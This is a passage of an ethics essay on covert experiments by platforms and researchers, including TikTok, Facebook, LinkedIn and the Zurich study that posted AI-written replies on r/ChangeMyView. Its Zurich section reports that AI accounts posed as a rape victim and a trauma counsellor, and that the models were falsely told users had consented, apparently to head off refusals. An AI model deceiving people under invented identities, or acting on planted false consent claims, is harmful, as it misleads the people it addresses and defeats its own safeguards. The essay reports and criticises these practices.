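OkCupid gave its users a match percentage and invited them to act on it. Users who read a clause about testing would learn that the site might change, but not that this particular 90% was made up. A specific statement from a company gives people a reason to stop wondering about the general possibilities in its terms, so the company can't use those possibilities as a defense when the statement turns out to be false.

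The Algo Refresh users have this complaint and a further one, because they had refused something. By pressing the button, they told TikTok to stop recommending videos on the old basis, and people can withdraw consent to what happens next even if they gave it freely before. A fake tool overrides that refusal and hides this from users, whereas an error message would have deceived nobody, and users could have tried again or put the phone down.

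A disclaimer about faults does not permit a company to fake a feature, though TikTok could point out that software companies rarely promise that every feature will work. A smoke alarm maker may warn buyers that alarms sometimes fail, but that warning does not permit it to sell a few without a sensor to see whether people notice.

A more explicit clause would be better. If the terms said "During tests, some safety tools may appear to work but do nothing", an adult who read and accepted them would be somewhat like a patient in a placebo trial. They would also have good reason to distrust every safety tool on the platform, which may be why no company would want to write the clause. The clause would not make such tests acceptable for children, who cannot give this kind of consent for themselves.

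The argument is weaker when the assurance is vague. New York also complains that TikTok called its app "safe" and safety its "top priority", according to State AG Report's *New York AG's Lawsuit Against TikTok Survives Motion to Dismiss*. These claims may be misleading, but users learn little from them about any particular test. By contrast, TikTok told parents in Texas that a setting called Restricted Mode would keep graphic material about drugs, nudity and violence out of a child's feed, but children could still reach it with the setting on. In September 2026 a judge ruled, without sending the question to a jury, that TikTok was liable for misleading the public about this (Stan, 2026, *A Texas judge has found TikTok liable for misleading parents*). The Texas case involved no experiment, but a parent who turns on Restricted Mode has refused that material about as clearly as anyone can.

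The users who never got the 2021 safeguard had not switched anything on, and TikTok had not told them they had it. In December 2021 the company announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos. In a US Senate letter (2026) to TikTok, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal object that the announcement did not mention the control group. Their complaint about openness is fair, but the word "testing" at least hints that not everyone has the new version. The argument from specific assurances is therefore a weak objection to this test, and TikTok needs a defence other than its terms only if they fail to cover the test for other reasons.

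### The need for a comparison group

The defence is that nobody can tell whether a safeguard works without comparing people who have it with people who don't. If TikTok had given the safeguard to everyone at once and users had then spent less time on the app, the cause might have been the safeguard, the end of the school holidays or a rival's new product. Blackburn and Blumenthal accept that testing for effectiveness is common practice, but they object to TikTok measuring the effect on engagement and including minors in the control group.

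The defence could cover some version of the 2021 test. Any staged rollout leaves some users without the change for a while, and TikTok gave the safeguard to nine users in ten, a larger share than usual. But Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* suggests that such a wide release means TikTok already thought the change was promising. If it did, it had less reason to make the remaining users wait for up to a year.

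TikTok also did not need a control group of 15 million people. When one group is much smaller than the other, its size largely determines how precise the comparison is. If about half of TikTok's users open the app on a given day, a control group of 15 million gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.04 percentage points in that share. A control group of 1.5 million, or 1% of US users, gives the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.12 points. The extra precision might matter to a company that sells advertising, but it is hard to see how it makes anyone safer. TikTok's own reviewers recommended shrinking the control group to below 1%, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok kept 10% of US users out* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's report. Detecting a very rare harm could require a larger group, but the stated reason for the trade-off was measuring daily users.

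The defence does not cover the fake tool. A placebo has a scientific use here, because people who think they have reset their feed may watch it differently for that reason alone, and only a fake reset can separate this effect from the effect of new recommendations. But that is a reason to recruit volunteers who know they may get a fake. If TikTok only wanted to know whether the tool changed how long people stayed, it could have offered the button to a random half of users and compared everyone offered it with everyone else. Or it could have told some of the people who pressed the button that their reset would start in a week. Both designs provide a comparison group without misleading anyone who asked for help into thinking they had received it.

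## What valid consent would leave unsettled

Suppose a platform has met every objection so far. Its users read and understood a clear notice about a mood experiment. Those who agreed took part, and those who declined kept their accounts. According to the fourth premise, the participants' consent is enough to make the experiment acceptable.

As with the borrowed car, though, consent removes only the complaint of the person who gives it. A cyclist frightened by the borrower's speeding never agreed to anything, and the owner's permission doesn't make the speeding any safer. Research ethicists treat consent similarly. *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* argues that informed consent does not ensure that a study is ethical, so it sets out seven requirements for medical studies. Subjects may consent to a study even if the researchers chose them unfairly or the results aren't worth the risks.

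### Friends who did not agree

People wrote the posts that Facebook hid in its 2012 emotion experiment, usually for their friends to read. Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger argue in their essay *How to Stop Facebook From Making Us Pawns in Its Corporate Agenda* that the company used some people's words to manipulate their friends. Someone who posted about a problem to vent might have helped make an unhappy friend sadder. She would never find out, because nobody outside Facebook can tell whose posts it used. Selinger and Hartzog later called this the problem of co-opted identity.

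Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity is that people share information in a particular setting and expect others to use it in ways that suit that setting. A person who writes about a bad day for her friends expects sympathy, or perhaps silence, but not that a company will use her post to test whether her bad mood can be spread to others.

A defender of Facebook can reply that these friends had accepted the terms too. This is a good reply, but it covers only people with accounts. If the terms said "We may use your posts to study your friends' moods", and everyone on the platform validly agreed, the friends who wrote the posts would have little left to complain about. No one has a right to a prominent place in a friend's feed either. But if a week of gloomy posts makes a man short-tempered, his wife and children have to put up with it whether or not they use Facebook.

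*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) contrasts online research with medicine, where consent is typically an individual act. Online, researchers who study one person often learn about, or affect, others in the same network. *Outer Limits* (2026) gives the example of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum whose moderators reported an unauthorised experiment that had added undisclosed AI-generated comments to its discussions. Researchers can avoid affecting a whole community by changing only what participants see on their own screens, but this doesn't work for studies of how behaviour spreads from one person to another, which have to measure effects on other people.

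### A message about voting

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, nearly every adult American who opened Facebook saw a message at the top of the feed encouraging them to vote. The message was part of an experiment reported in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012). Adam Kramer, who later ran the emotion experiment, was one of the researchers. About 60 million people saw a link for finding their polling place, an "I Voted" button, a count of the users who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had. Another 611,000 saw the same message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public records of who had voted.

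Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw a message with their friends' faces than among people who saw no message, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.06 and 0.72 points. The version without faces had no measurable effect. Bond and colleagues calculate that the message directly led about 60,000 people to vote and led another 280,000 to vote because close friends had seen it. So a user who refused to take part could still have voted because a friend had taken part.

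Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, found a smaller effect of 0.24 points, but could not rule out chance without adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010. They estimated that the experiment produced 270,000 extra voters in total, two thirds of them through friends. The exact numbers are uncertain, but both experiments suggest that much of the effect reaches people indirectly.

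The experiment was only partly covert, since anyone could see that Facebook was urging them to vote. But users took part unwittingly, as National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* points out, and few could have guessed that researchers were testing the effect of showing them their friends' faces.

Even a seemingly harmless message encouraging people to vote, shown to groups Facebook chose at random, could change an election result that affects everyone. Bond and colleagues mention that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Suppose two million people in one state see the message and it raises their turnout by 0.39 percentage points, adding 7,800 voters. If 55% of them vote for one candidate and the rest for the other, the first candidate gains a net 780 votes, enough to overturn a result like Florida's. If a company showed the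 message only to a million supporters of one candidate, the gain could be 3,900. Those supporters might all have gladly agreed to see it, but the result would also affect the other candidate's supporters.

It doesn't follow that everyone affected should have a veto. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, points out that anyone who drives imposes a tiny risk on each pedestrian, while a driver who stays at home instead very slightly raises the chance that the floor will collapse on the neighbour below. The pedestrian and the neighbour can't both have a right to refuse, because the driver has to be somewhere. Steel argues that communities decide through their laws which risks people may impose on one another, so in a democratic state, researchers who follow the law already have the community's permission.

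That is persuasive for a medical trial, but less so for a covert experiment on a platform, because voters can't make rules about a practice they have never heard of. Even for medical research, according to Steel, US regulations set no specific limits on the risks to people outside the study. Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018) also complain, in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*, that research regulation handles such risks poorly. Steel cites an ethics report on proposals to infect volunteers with the Zika virus, which recommended keeping the risk to outsiders close to zero because they "generally cannot know about, protect themselves from, or consent to" it. People who live with the result of an election are in the same position if a platform has secretly experimented on turnout.

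### LinkedIn's contact suggestions

From 2015 to 2019, LinkedIn experimented on its users by randomly giving them different versions of its "People You May Know" algorithm. Some versions led users to form more "weak ties", or connections with acquaintances, and others led them to form fewer. Sociologists have long thought that acquaintances are more useful than close friends for finding work, because they hear about different jobs. The first round, in 2015, included more than four million people, and the second, in 2019, included more than 16 million. The journal *Science* published the results in September 2022.

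Relatively weak ties were twice as effective as strong ones in helping people get jobs, according to *LinkedIn ran social experiments on 20 million users over five years*, a New York Times report reprinted by Jordan News. Moderately weak ties worked best. The chance of getting a job through a contact rose with the number of mutual friends up to about ten, then fell. The study counted a job as coming through a contact if the user joined a company where the contact had started at least a year earlier, and the two had been connected for at least a year. Because LinkedIn randomly assigned users different versions of its contact suggestions, the study can show that the suggestions made a difference overall, but not that the contact helped in any single case.

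The study recorded 600,000 new jobs during the experiments, but people would have found many of them anyway. UPI (2022) therefore overstates the experiments' effect when it reports that they generated 600,000 jobs.

LinkedIn responded that it had "acted consistently with" its user agreement, its privacy policy and members' settings. The privacy policy mentioned research on workplace trends, but neither it nor the policy for outside researchers stated that LinkedIn might experiment on members. In the policy for outside researchers, LinkedIn promised that those researchers would not "experiment or perform tests on our members". LinkedIn also said it had done the research "without any experimentation on members", which is hard to reconcile with the study's description of millions of "experimental subjects". *Science* said it had understood that the experiments followed the user agreements.

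Karthik Rajkumar, a LinkedIn scientist and co-author, told members that the study left everyone on the site better off and nobody worse off. But if weak ties help people find work, users whose version gave them fewer weak ties had a worse chance of finding it than other users. Michael Zimmer of Marquette University made this point, saying that some users apparently had better access to job opportunities. Rajkumar's claim also leaves out other applicants, who may lose out when a user gets a job through a new contact, even if they never joined LinkedIn.

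Valid consent would answer Zimmer's objection for the users, but not for the rival applicants. If the users had knowingly agreed to random assignment before anyone knew which version was better, those who got the worse one would have no more to complain about than people who lose a fair lottery.

Sinan Aral, an MIT professor who worked on the study, defended the experiments as a way to find a better algorithm for everyone. That is a serious argument, since LinkedIn has to suggest contacts somehow and could have been using a worse method without knowing it. But when the study appeared, LinkedIn had applied the findings to other features and had not used them to change "People You May Know". Catherine Flick of De Montfort University thought the study was closer to corporate marketing, because it suggests that job seekers should spend more time on LinkedIn.

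Klugman notes in a Hastings Center essay that MIT's ethics review board approved the study, but nobody debriefed the users. Even if users had consented, LinkedIn would have had good reason to tell them what it learned. Those who were shown mostly close contacts could then have looked for some acquaintances.

### Rare harms and small averages

A tiny average effect can mean that everyone is slightly affected or that a few people are badly affected. Suppose 300,000 people rate their mood on a 100-point scale, and an experiment lowers the average by 0.1 points. Everyone's mood could have fallen by 0.1 points, or 1,500 people's moods could have fallen by 20 points while the other 298,500 people felt no change.

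Rarer harms are even harder to detect. Suppose, again using invented rates, that 6,000 of the 300,000 have severe depression, that 1% of these would normally harm themselves during the week, and that the experiment raises this to 1.2%. There would then be 72 cases instead of 60, or one extra case for every 25,000 people in the whole group. Even if the company counted every case and compared the total with that of a control group of the same size, chance alone would typically produce a gap of 11 or 12 (√(60 + 72)), so 12 extra cases would not stand out.

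A consent notice could accurately give the average risk of serious harm as one in 25,000, and most people might accept that risk. But for users with severe depression, the extra risk would be one in 500, and they would need to know that figure to decide sensibly whether to consent.

Nancy Smyth, a social work scholar quoted by the University at Buffalo (2014), thought Facebook's emotion experiment might have led to self-harm or even suicides among vulnerable users. She argued that we will never know, because Facebook had no protections for human subjects in place. She is right that we won't, but the usual protections might not have revealed a handful of extra cases either. They could still have helped prevent some, for instance by excluding people known to be at risk and giving every participant someone to contact.

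Researchers also fail to foresee some harms. In Good Authority's *Was the Facebook emotion experiment unethical?*, two researchers recall asking students to describe a day that had made them anxious. They expected missed buses and forgotten homework, but one student described a harrowing day of military service in Iraq. They found this out because they read the answers. Facebook's researchers read none of the posts in their experiment, which was good for privacy but meant they could not have noticed a similar case.

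### Duties that remain after consent

A climber who joins a course accepts that she might fall, but the instructor still has to check her rope. Similarly, someone who agrees to a mood experiment accepts that she might feel worse, but she does not agree to carelessness, such as running the experiment for longer than necessary or ignoring signs that it is hurting people. By that standard, TikTok would have had to justify withholding a safety change from 15 million users even if all of them had agreed to be in a test.

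There is good reason to think that the company's duty to watch for harm survives even when a user has agreed to waive it. An experienced climber might knowingly go up with a partner who refuses to check anything, because she can check the rope herself. A user in a covert experiment doesn't know when it is running or whether it is the reason she feels miserable, so if the company doesn't watch for harm, nobody will.

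The risk is greater when people depend on a platform for their income. Weiss (2024), in *The Disempowering Effects of Experimentation on Humans*, describes platforms that covertly tested different ways of scoring freelancers' work. The tests changed the freelancers' ratings and how much work they got. The freelancers had waived their rights when they created their accounts, and when they tried to complain, chatbots blocked their messages. Their income and well-being declined. Even if the tests caused only part of that decline, the platforms had blocked complaints from the people most likely to notice a problem.

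Experiments also give companies knowledge about people that outlasts the experiment. In *Privacy and A/B Experiments*, Felten (2015) imagines a social network called Wo, whose users can post only that they are happy or sad. Wo can see that two friends, Alice and Bob, are often sad at the same time. It can't easily tell by observation alone whether Bob's mood affects Alice's or whether they both dislike the weather in their town. So Wo sometimes tells Alice that Bob is sad when he is happy, and records whether she then becomes sad too. Wo learns how easily it can change her mood, and she has no way to find out that it knows.

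Felten accepts that one experiment usually reveals very little about any individual. If Alice is sad 30% of the time, and Wo checks her status four times after a false report and four times after a true one, chance alone typically shifts the difference between her two rates of sadness by about 32 percentage points. With 400 checks of each kind, the shift falls to about three points. The privacy problem is therefore small for a single week's study but could become serious on a platform that tests constantly and keeps each person's results.

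Alice's consent to the experiment does not settle what Wo may do with what it learns from it. She might agree to a week of false reports for the sake of science and still object if Wo later used how strongly Bob's moods affect her to sell her things. Wo could promise to delete her results, but it would keep what it had learned about people like her, most of whom had not consented to anything.

### What adults may accept for themselves

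The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* asks when it is acceptable to expose some people to risks of harm for the potential benefit of others. A libertarian would answer that it is acceptable when the people exposed agree. Adults may box, climb mountains and work on fishing boats, which are all far more dangerous than reading gloomy posts for a week. If they understand a mood experiment and want to take part, forbidding it for their own good seems condescending.

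This reply is convincing against anyone who would ban such experiments purely to protect the participants. It may also narrow the company's duty of care, since people can accept a known risk that a more cautious company would have avoided. But libertarians have to take the first three premises more seriously than anyone, because their argument depends almost entirely on consent. The reply does not cover children or support a company that relies on an unread clause.

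Valid consent also covers only risks to the people who agreed. Felten thinks some experiments are unethical even if every participant consents, and one of his examples is a test of whether a service can incite ethnic violence in a war-torn region. A libertarian should agree, because the victims of the violence never consented. Milder risks to outsiders are harder for the libertarian to deal with. If nobody may impose any risk on others without their consent, LinkedIn would need permission from every rival applicant, and Steel's driver could neither go out nor stay in. If small risks to others are acceptable, someone has to decide which are small enough, and the participants can't decide that on other people's behalf.

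## Whether covert experiments can be justified without consent

A company that cannot show its users consented could argue that it never needed their consent. The best-known case for this view, made by the bioethicist Michelle Meyer, does not depend on the terms of service. In *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study and Fail to Study Their Customers* (2018), Meyer calls the content of these terms "close to morally irrelevant" because virtually no one reads them.

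### The A/B illusion

In their New York Times opinion piece *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, Meyer and Chabris ask readers to imagine a chief executive whose company adds money to whatever its employees save for retirement. She worries that some employees save too little, and suspects that the company's usual letter about the scheme would work better if it also told each employee how much colleagues of a similar age were saving. To find out, she would have to send the new letter to a random half of the staff without explaining the experiment beforehand, because that would change how they behave.

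Nobody would expect her to ask for consent before sending everyone the old letter, or before sending everyone the new one. If she may do either on a hunch, it is hard to see why she may not toss a coin for each employee and find out which letter helps. Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, gave the name "A/B illusion" to the mistake of finding the comparison more suspicious than imposing one untested version on everybody. (People do often react this way, as Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) found in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*.)

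The argument is appealing partly because hunches are unreliable. When the engineer Greg Linden suggested that Amazon recommend products based on what was in a customer's basket, a senior marketing executive forbade it, expecting it to distract people from paying. Linden tested it anyway, and the recommendations sold so much that Amazon was losing a noticeable amount of money without them.

That example is about sales, but Meyer applies the same reasoning to users' welfare. Before Facebook's emotion experiment, academic studies disagreed about whether friends' cheerful posts, gloomy posts or neither made readers feel worse, and Facebook could run an experiment large enough to settle the question. *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (Meyer, 2015) argues that Facebook would have shirked its responsibility and exploited its users if it had ignored the evidence. In a statement that Yarkoni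 quotes, Kramer similarly said Facebook wanted to investigate the common worry that friends' positive posts make people feel left out.

Meyer's defence is narrower than the title of the opinion piece suggests. She defends only low-risk tests of a company's own practices, on people who stand to benefit from the results, when asking for consent would ruin the data and not just be inconvenient. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann read the piece as an excuse for companies to avoid ethics boards. Meyer replied that she favours outside review and debriefing, and that Facebook and the Cornell researchers should have sought review and told the subjects afterwards.

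### When one of the versions is wrong

Meyer argues that if a company may give everyone version A, and may give everyone version B, it may assign the two at random. Both conditions hold for the retirement letters. But OkCupid had no right to tell every badly matched pair that they were a 90% match, and TikTok would have no right to give everybody a reset button that did nothing. The argument therefore does not support trying either on a few thousand people.

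Facebook's experiment is a harder case, because Meyer's argument fits its milder changes to the feed much better than its severe ones. The company has to rank posts somehow, and it could have launched a feed with slightly fewer cheerful posts if it thought people would like it. But it is difficult to imagine Facebook launching, or defending, a feed that left out up to 90% of friends' happy posts at each viewing.

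Meyer accepts that some practices are wrong whether or not anyone tests them. If Facebook adjusted its feed to swing an election, she writes, the right response would be to stop it, not to measure how well it worked. But she warns against attacking an experiment as an indirect way of attacking the practice behind it. That is a fair warning to Facebook's critics, because if ranking posts by how long they keep people scrolling is harmful, it was already harming hundreds of millions of users before Kramer's experiment began.

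Companies also run tests to find out what they can do without customers noticing. Gary Loveman, who ran the casino company Caesars, wanted to know whether gamblers could tell a slot machine that keeps 5% of their bets from one that keeps 7%. He calculated that a player would need about 40 hours to be confident of the difference. He put both kinds on the casino floor, and customers used them equally often. The 7% machines earned 40% more gross profit, so Caesars adopted them everywhere.

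The legal scholar Ryan Calo raised this kind of test in an objection to Meyer, saying that firms sometimes experiment "to extract rent", meaning to take more from customers without giving them more in return. Meyer agrees that her defence doesn't cover such tests. She adds that if it is ethical for a casino to keep 7%, it doesn't become unethical because the casino learned from an experiment that customers will tolerate it.

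That is true of one practice considered alone, but testing also changes which practices a company ends up with. Suppose a company writes 20 messages to discourage people from cancelling a subscription, and their effects on cancellations vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A manager who can't tell which messages work and picks one by instinct will, on average, do no better than the average message. A manager who tests all 20 on enough customers will find the most effective one, which will typically beat the average by about 1.9 points. If the messages work by making people feel guilty or confused, customers are better off with the manager who guesses. Meyer's argument depends on the company wanting to know which version is better for the people receiving it.

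Another objection is that the public gets little in return. Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year by 2016, and a user of Microsoft's search engine Bing was in about 15 on any given day. Yarkoni notes that almost every company hides its results, and that Facebook drew criticism partly because it published. He and Meyer both fear that such criticism discourages companies from publishing. It probably does, which is a good reason to require them to disclose what they find.

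Meyer replies that users don't need a journal article to benefit from a test that improves a service they use every day. But she adds that a company may have a duty to tell users what it learned if it tests them without their consent, exposes them to some added risk, learns something important and then changes nothing. Users who don't know about the test can't check whether the company has met any such duty.

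### The conditions for waiving consent

Under the Common Rule, an ethics review board can waive informed consent for an academic study that meets certain conditions. Yarkoni quotes four of these conditions from the version in force in 2014 and argues that many boards would have granted Facebook a waiver "without blinking".

One condition is that the research poses no more than minimal risk. The Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, describes a low-risk study as one with only the sort of risk people face in daily life. Yarkoni thinks Facebook's experiment easily meets this standard, since feeds vary all the time. For someone who lost a tenth of their friends' happy posts, the week was probably no worse than one in which a few friends had bad luck.

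But the comparison with daily life has a weakness when the experimenter controls part of that life. If a feed already makes people miserable, an experiment that makes them equally miserable in a new way would count as minimal risk. Meyer raises another difficulty, that a board must give each study a single risk rating although the subjects differ. A careful board would at least have asked Facebook to exclude minors and limit how many posts it left out of each person's feed.

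The waiver must also not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare. This has to refer to rights other than the right to give or refuse consent, or no board could ever grant a waiver. One such right might be not to be told something false that they will act on. OkCupid's false scores fail on that reading. Facebook told nobody anything false during the experiment, so whether it passes depends on whether people have a right not to be covertly manipulated. Anyone who thinks such a right exists will reject Yarkoni's conclusion here, however small the risk.

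The next condition is that the research could not practicably be carried out without the waiver. Yarkoni gives two reasons to think Facebook met this condition: its internal policy probably ruled out asking for consent, and asking would have distorted the results. The first reason is weak, because a company can change its own policy. The second is better, but nobody knows how much a notice that didn't say when the experiment would run would have distorted the results, so a board could reasonably have decided either way.

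Finally, subjects must receive additional relevant information afterwards "whenever appropriate". Yarkoni concedes that this condition is the doubtful one. He suggests that Facebook could not be expected to debrief people every time it changes the feed, and that users have accepted an agreement authorising such changes. This argument relies again on users' acceptance of the terms, which a waiver was supposed to make unnecessary. Facebook could also have debriefed the subjects easily, by putting a paragraph about the experiment at the top of their feeds, as it had done with its message about voting. Yarkoni himself thinks a board would almost certainly have asked for some kind of debriefing.

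A board could therefore defensibly have approved a gentler experiment on adults, with an explanation to the subjects afterwards. The board would have needed to make that decision because researchers are poor judges of the risks of studies they want to run. Meyer says the same of anyone who enrols people without asking them, including journalists and corporate data scientists. If the subjects can't weigh the risks themselves, somebody with less at stake in the project should do it for them.

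### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

People on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there to see how often the replies changed people's minds. The archive that moderators later released contains 1,532 comments from more than 30 accounts (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026, *How Far Did They Go?*). For some replies, other AI models first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

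The accounts used invented personal histories. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that one claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and another a black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed an identity in the first person. Their count includes ordinary claims, such as having a certain job, but all the claims were false because a language model wrote every comment.

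The researchers' instructions to the models also falsely stated that the Reddit users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to iAfrica. Presumably the researchers expected that the models might otherwise refuse because the users had not consented.

In April 2024 the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan as one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The committee called the study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The advice was not binding. The researchers broke the platform's rules and told nobody on the forum until they had finished collecting data. Pursuit's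 *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the committee had considered arguments based on values, and that the researchers never sought approval for switching to personalised replies.

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. In a statement to the moderators, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said that the topic's importance to society made the study crucial "even if it meant disobeying the rules". They also said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment by hand to make sure it was harmless. The manual checks make their position worse in one respect, because someone in Zurich read a made-up account of being raped and allowed it, whereas nobody at Facebook read the posts its software hid.

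The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation", according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. They complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university replied that the project yielded important insights, that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, but it formally warned the principal investigator. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish and withdrew public access to their draft.

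404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers* that the university refused to name the researchers and said its committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. Reddit improved its tools for detecting similar accounts, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Blonski, a Swiss data protection official, told SWI swissinfo.ch that she was concerned about the apparent profiling of users, but first had to establish whether to investigate the university or individual researchers.

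### Whether the benefits outweighed the risks

The researchers defended the study by arguing that its benefits outweighed its risks. They also described the forum as an ethical setting because its users ask for arguments against their own views. This second point is their best, because people who post on r/ChangeMyView have invited strangers to persuade them, while people who open a Facebook feed have not.

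But the invitation was to other people, and it did not extend to made-up evidence. Someone who reads that a rape victim holds a certain view about how courts should treat rape has a reason to take that view more seriously. If the victim does not exist, the reader has changed their mind because of testimony that nobody gave, which is harder to inspect than a bad argument from an AI.

Meyer's argument does not justify the researchers' experiment either. It applies to someone already entitled to choose what everyone gets, as an employer can choose which letters it sends. A university has no right to fill a forum with undisclosed bots, so it can't defend using a smaller number as a comparison between two permissible policies.

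Hurst assessed the study using tests much like the conditions for a waiver. She asks whether the risk is low, whether any other method could answer the question and whether the knowledge is worth it. She also wants subjects to be told about the study as soon as possible and given a chance to withdraw their data. She said the trauma therapist persona would probably have kept the study from qualifying as low-risk, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. She admitted that she might not have foreseen this persona had she been on the committee, but she would still have required a debriefing and the moderators' permission.

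Other researchers have studied AI persuasion with participants' consent. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), everyone agreed to take part but did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the researchers told participants at the end which they had talked to. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView, without posting anything there.

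The Zurich team could reply that people in a recruited study behave differently from people arguing for their own reasons, and there is good evidence that the setting matters. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) gave some participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to take an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. A single open conversation in a conventional survey experiment moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, or to about the 64th percentile. Someone who had only the survey result would badly overestimate the effect of covert persuasion in ordinary use.

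A realistic study can be valuable, but only if it can answer its question. The Zurich draft reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judging by how often users marked their view as changed. Pursuit objects that the researchers did not control for bots, trolls, deleted posts or the forum's reward system. Some of the users the AI persuaded may not have been human. Meyer notes that when a study is too badly designed to answer its question, any risk it imposes is gratuitous.

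By abandoning publication, the researchers also gave up much of the benefit that was supposed to justify the experiment. Jaidka and Ahmed did analyse the comments, and found that the AI relied on outside sources and claims of personal experience far more than human commenters on the forum usually do. But they could do this because the moderators had archived the comments, so it would be odd for the researchers to take credit for the findings.

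The harms included damage to the forum itself. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would go on trusting that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. When the university judged the risks to be minimal, it considered trauma to individuals but seems to have left out damage to the community.

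### Breaking the community's rules

Unlike Facebook, the Zurich researchers could not cite terms that allowed what they did. The forum banned undisclosed AI, and Reddit banned misleading impersonation. If accepting terms settles what is permissible, then the researchers wronged Reddit, since they had to accept its terms to open their accounts.

Someone who gives little weight to unread terms can also object, even though many people on the forum had probably never read its rules. People need to have read a clause that permits something surprising, such as a mood experiment, because they would not otherwise expect it, but they can rely on a rule that forbids something surprising without reading it, because they already assume it won't happen. Users who thought they were arguing with human beings were right about what the rules allowed, even if they had never read them.

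Breaking the rules also seems to have been wrong in its own right, though this is less clear, because the fake rape victim would have deceived people just as badly if the forum had never banned AI. But suppose a forum bans all AI comments, and a researcher posts some that are clearly labelled. Nobody is deceived, but the researcher has overridden the members' decision to keep the forum a place for people to argue with people. This seems to wrong the community as a whole, though less seriously than inventing a rape does.

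How serious it is to break a platform's rule depends on what the rule is for. Researchers who want to know whether a housing site shows fewer flats to black users may have to open fake accounts, which the site's terms may forbid. That rule mainly protects the company from scrutiny. If breaking it were always seriously wrong, any company could make it wrong to investigate them just by forbidding it in their terms. The rule that researchers broke on r/ChangeMyView, by contrast, protected the people they were deceiving.

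Hurst compares the moderators to the head of a school, whom researchers would ask before studying the pupils. Asking the moderators would not have spoiled the experiment, because they could have kept the secret. The researchers may have expected them to refuse, but, as a reader of Retraction Watch commented, that is never an acceptable reason for not asking. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, a statement by Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research condemned the study but defended experiments done openly. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to give researchers data and help, especially if they explained their plans beforehand.

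## What users and the public object to

Reddit users protested against the Zurich experiment, as Facebook users had against the emotion experiment in 2014. Such protests do not prove that people never accepted covert manipulation, though critics of platforms often treat them as proof. The protesters are self-selected, and they may dislike the manipulation, the experiment, the company or all three.

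### Comments on the Facebook study

Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, analysed 2,790 reader comments on 20 news articles to find out what had bothered people about Facebook's experiment. They took 12 of the articles from a list Grimmelmann had compiled and found eight earlier ones with a keyword search. All 20 came from American or British outlets. Unlike surveys about research ethics, which reach only people willing to take part in research, comments can include the views of those who dislike it most.

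Hallinan and colleagues sorted the reactions into four groups. Some commenters had not known that Facebook experimented on anyone, and would apparently have minded any experiment. "At least lab rats get paid in chow," one wrote. The manipulation alarmed others. Many of them seem to have first learned from the news that Facebook selected posts, and some worried about missing a friend's call for help. A third group was hostile to Facebook but not surprised, and blamed users for being naive. Many in this group did not use Facebook themselves. The last group saw nothing wrong, often because they knew that software companies routinely run A/B tests.

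"You agreed to this" does not appear as a separate kind of response. One commenter came close by writing that anyone who joins any group knows "that you are going to be manipulated". Another wrote that Facebook could do whatever it wanted with its own platform, and that people who disliked its rules should build their own. The first claim is about what users should expect and the second is about ownership. Neither depends on what Facebook's policy said, so people could reach the same conclusion as Kramer and his co-authors without relying on their argument about the terms.

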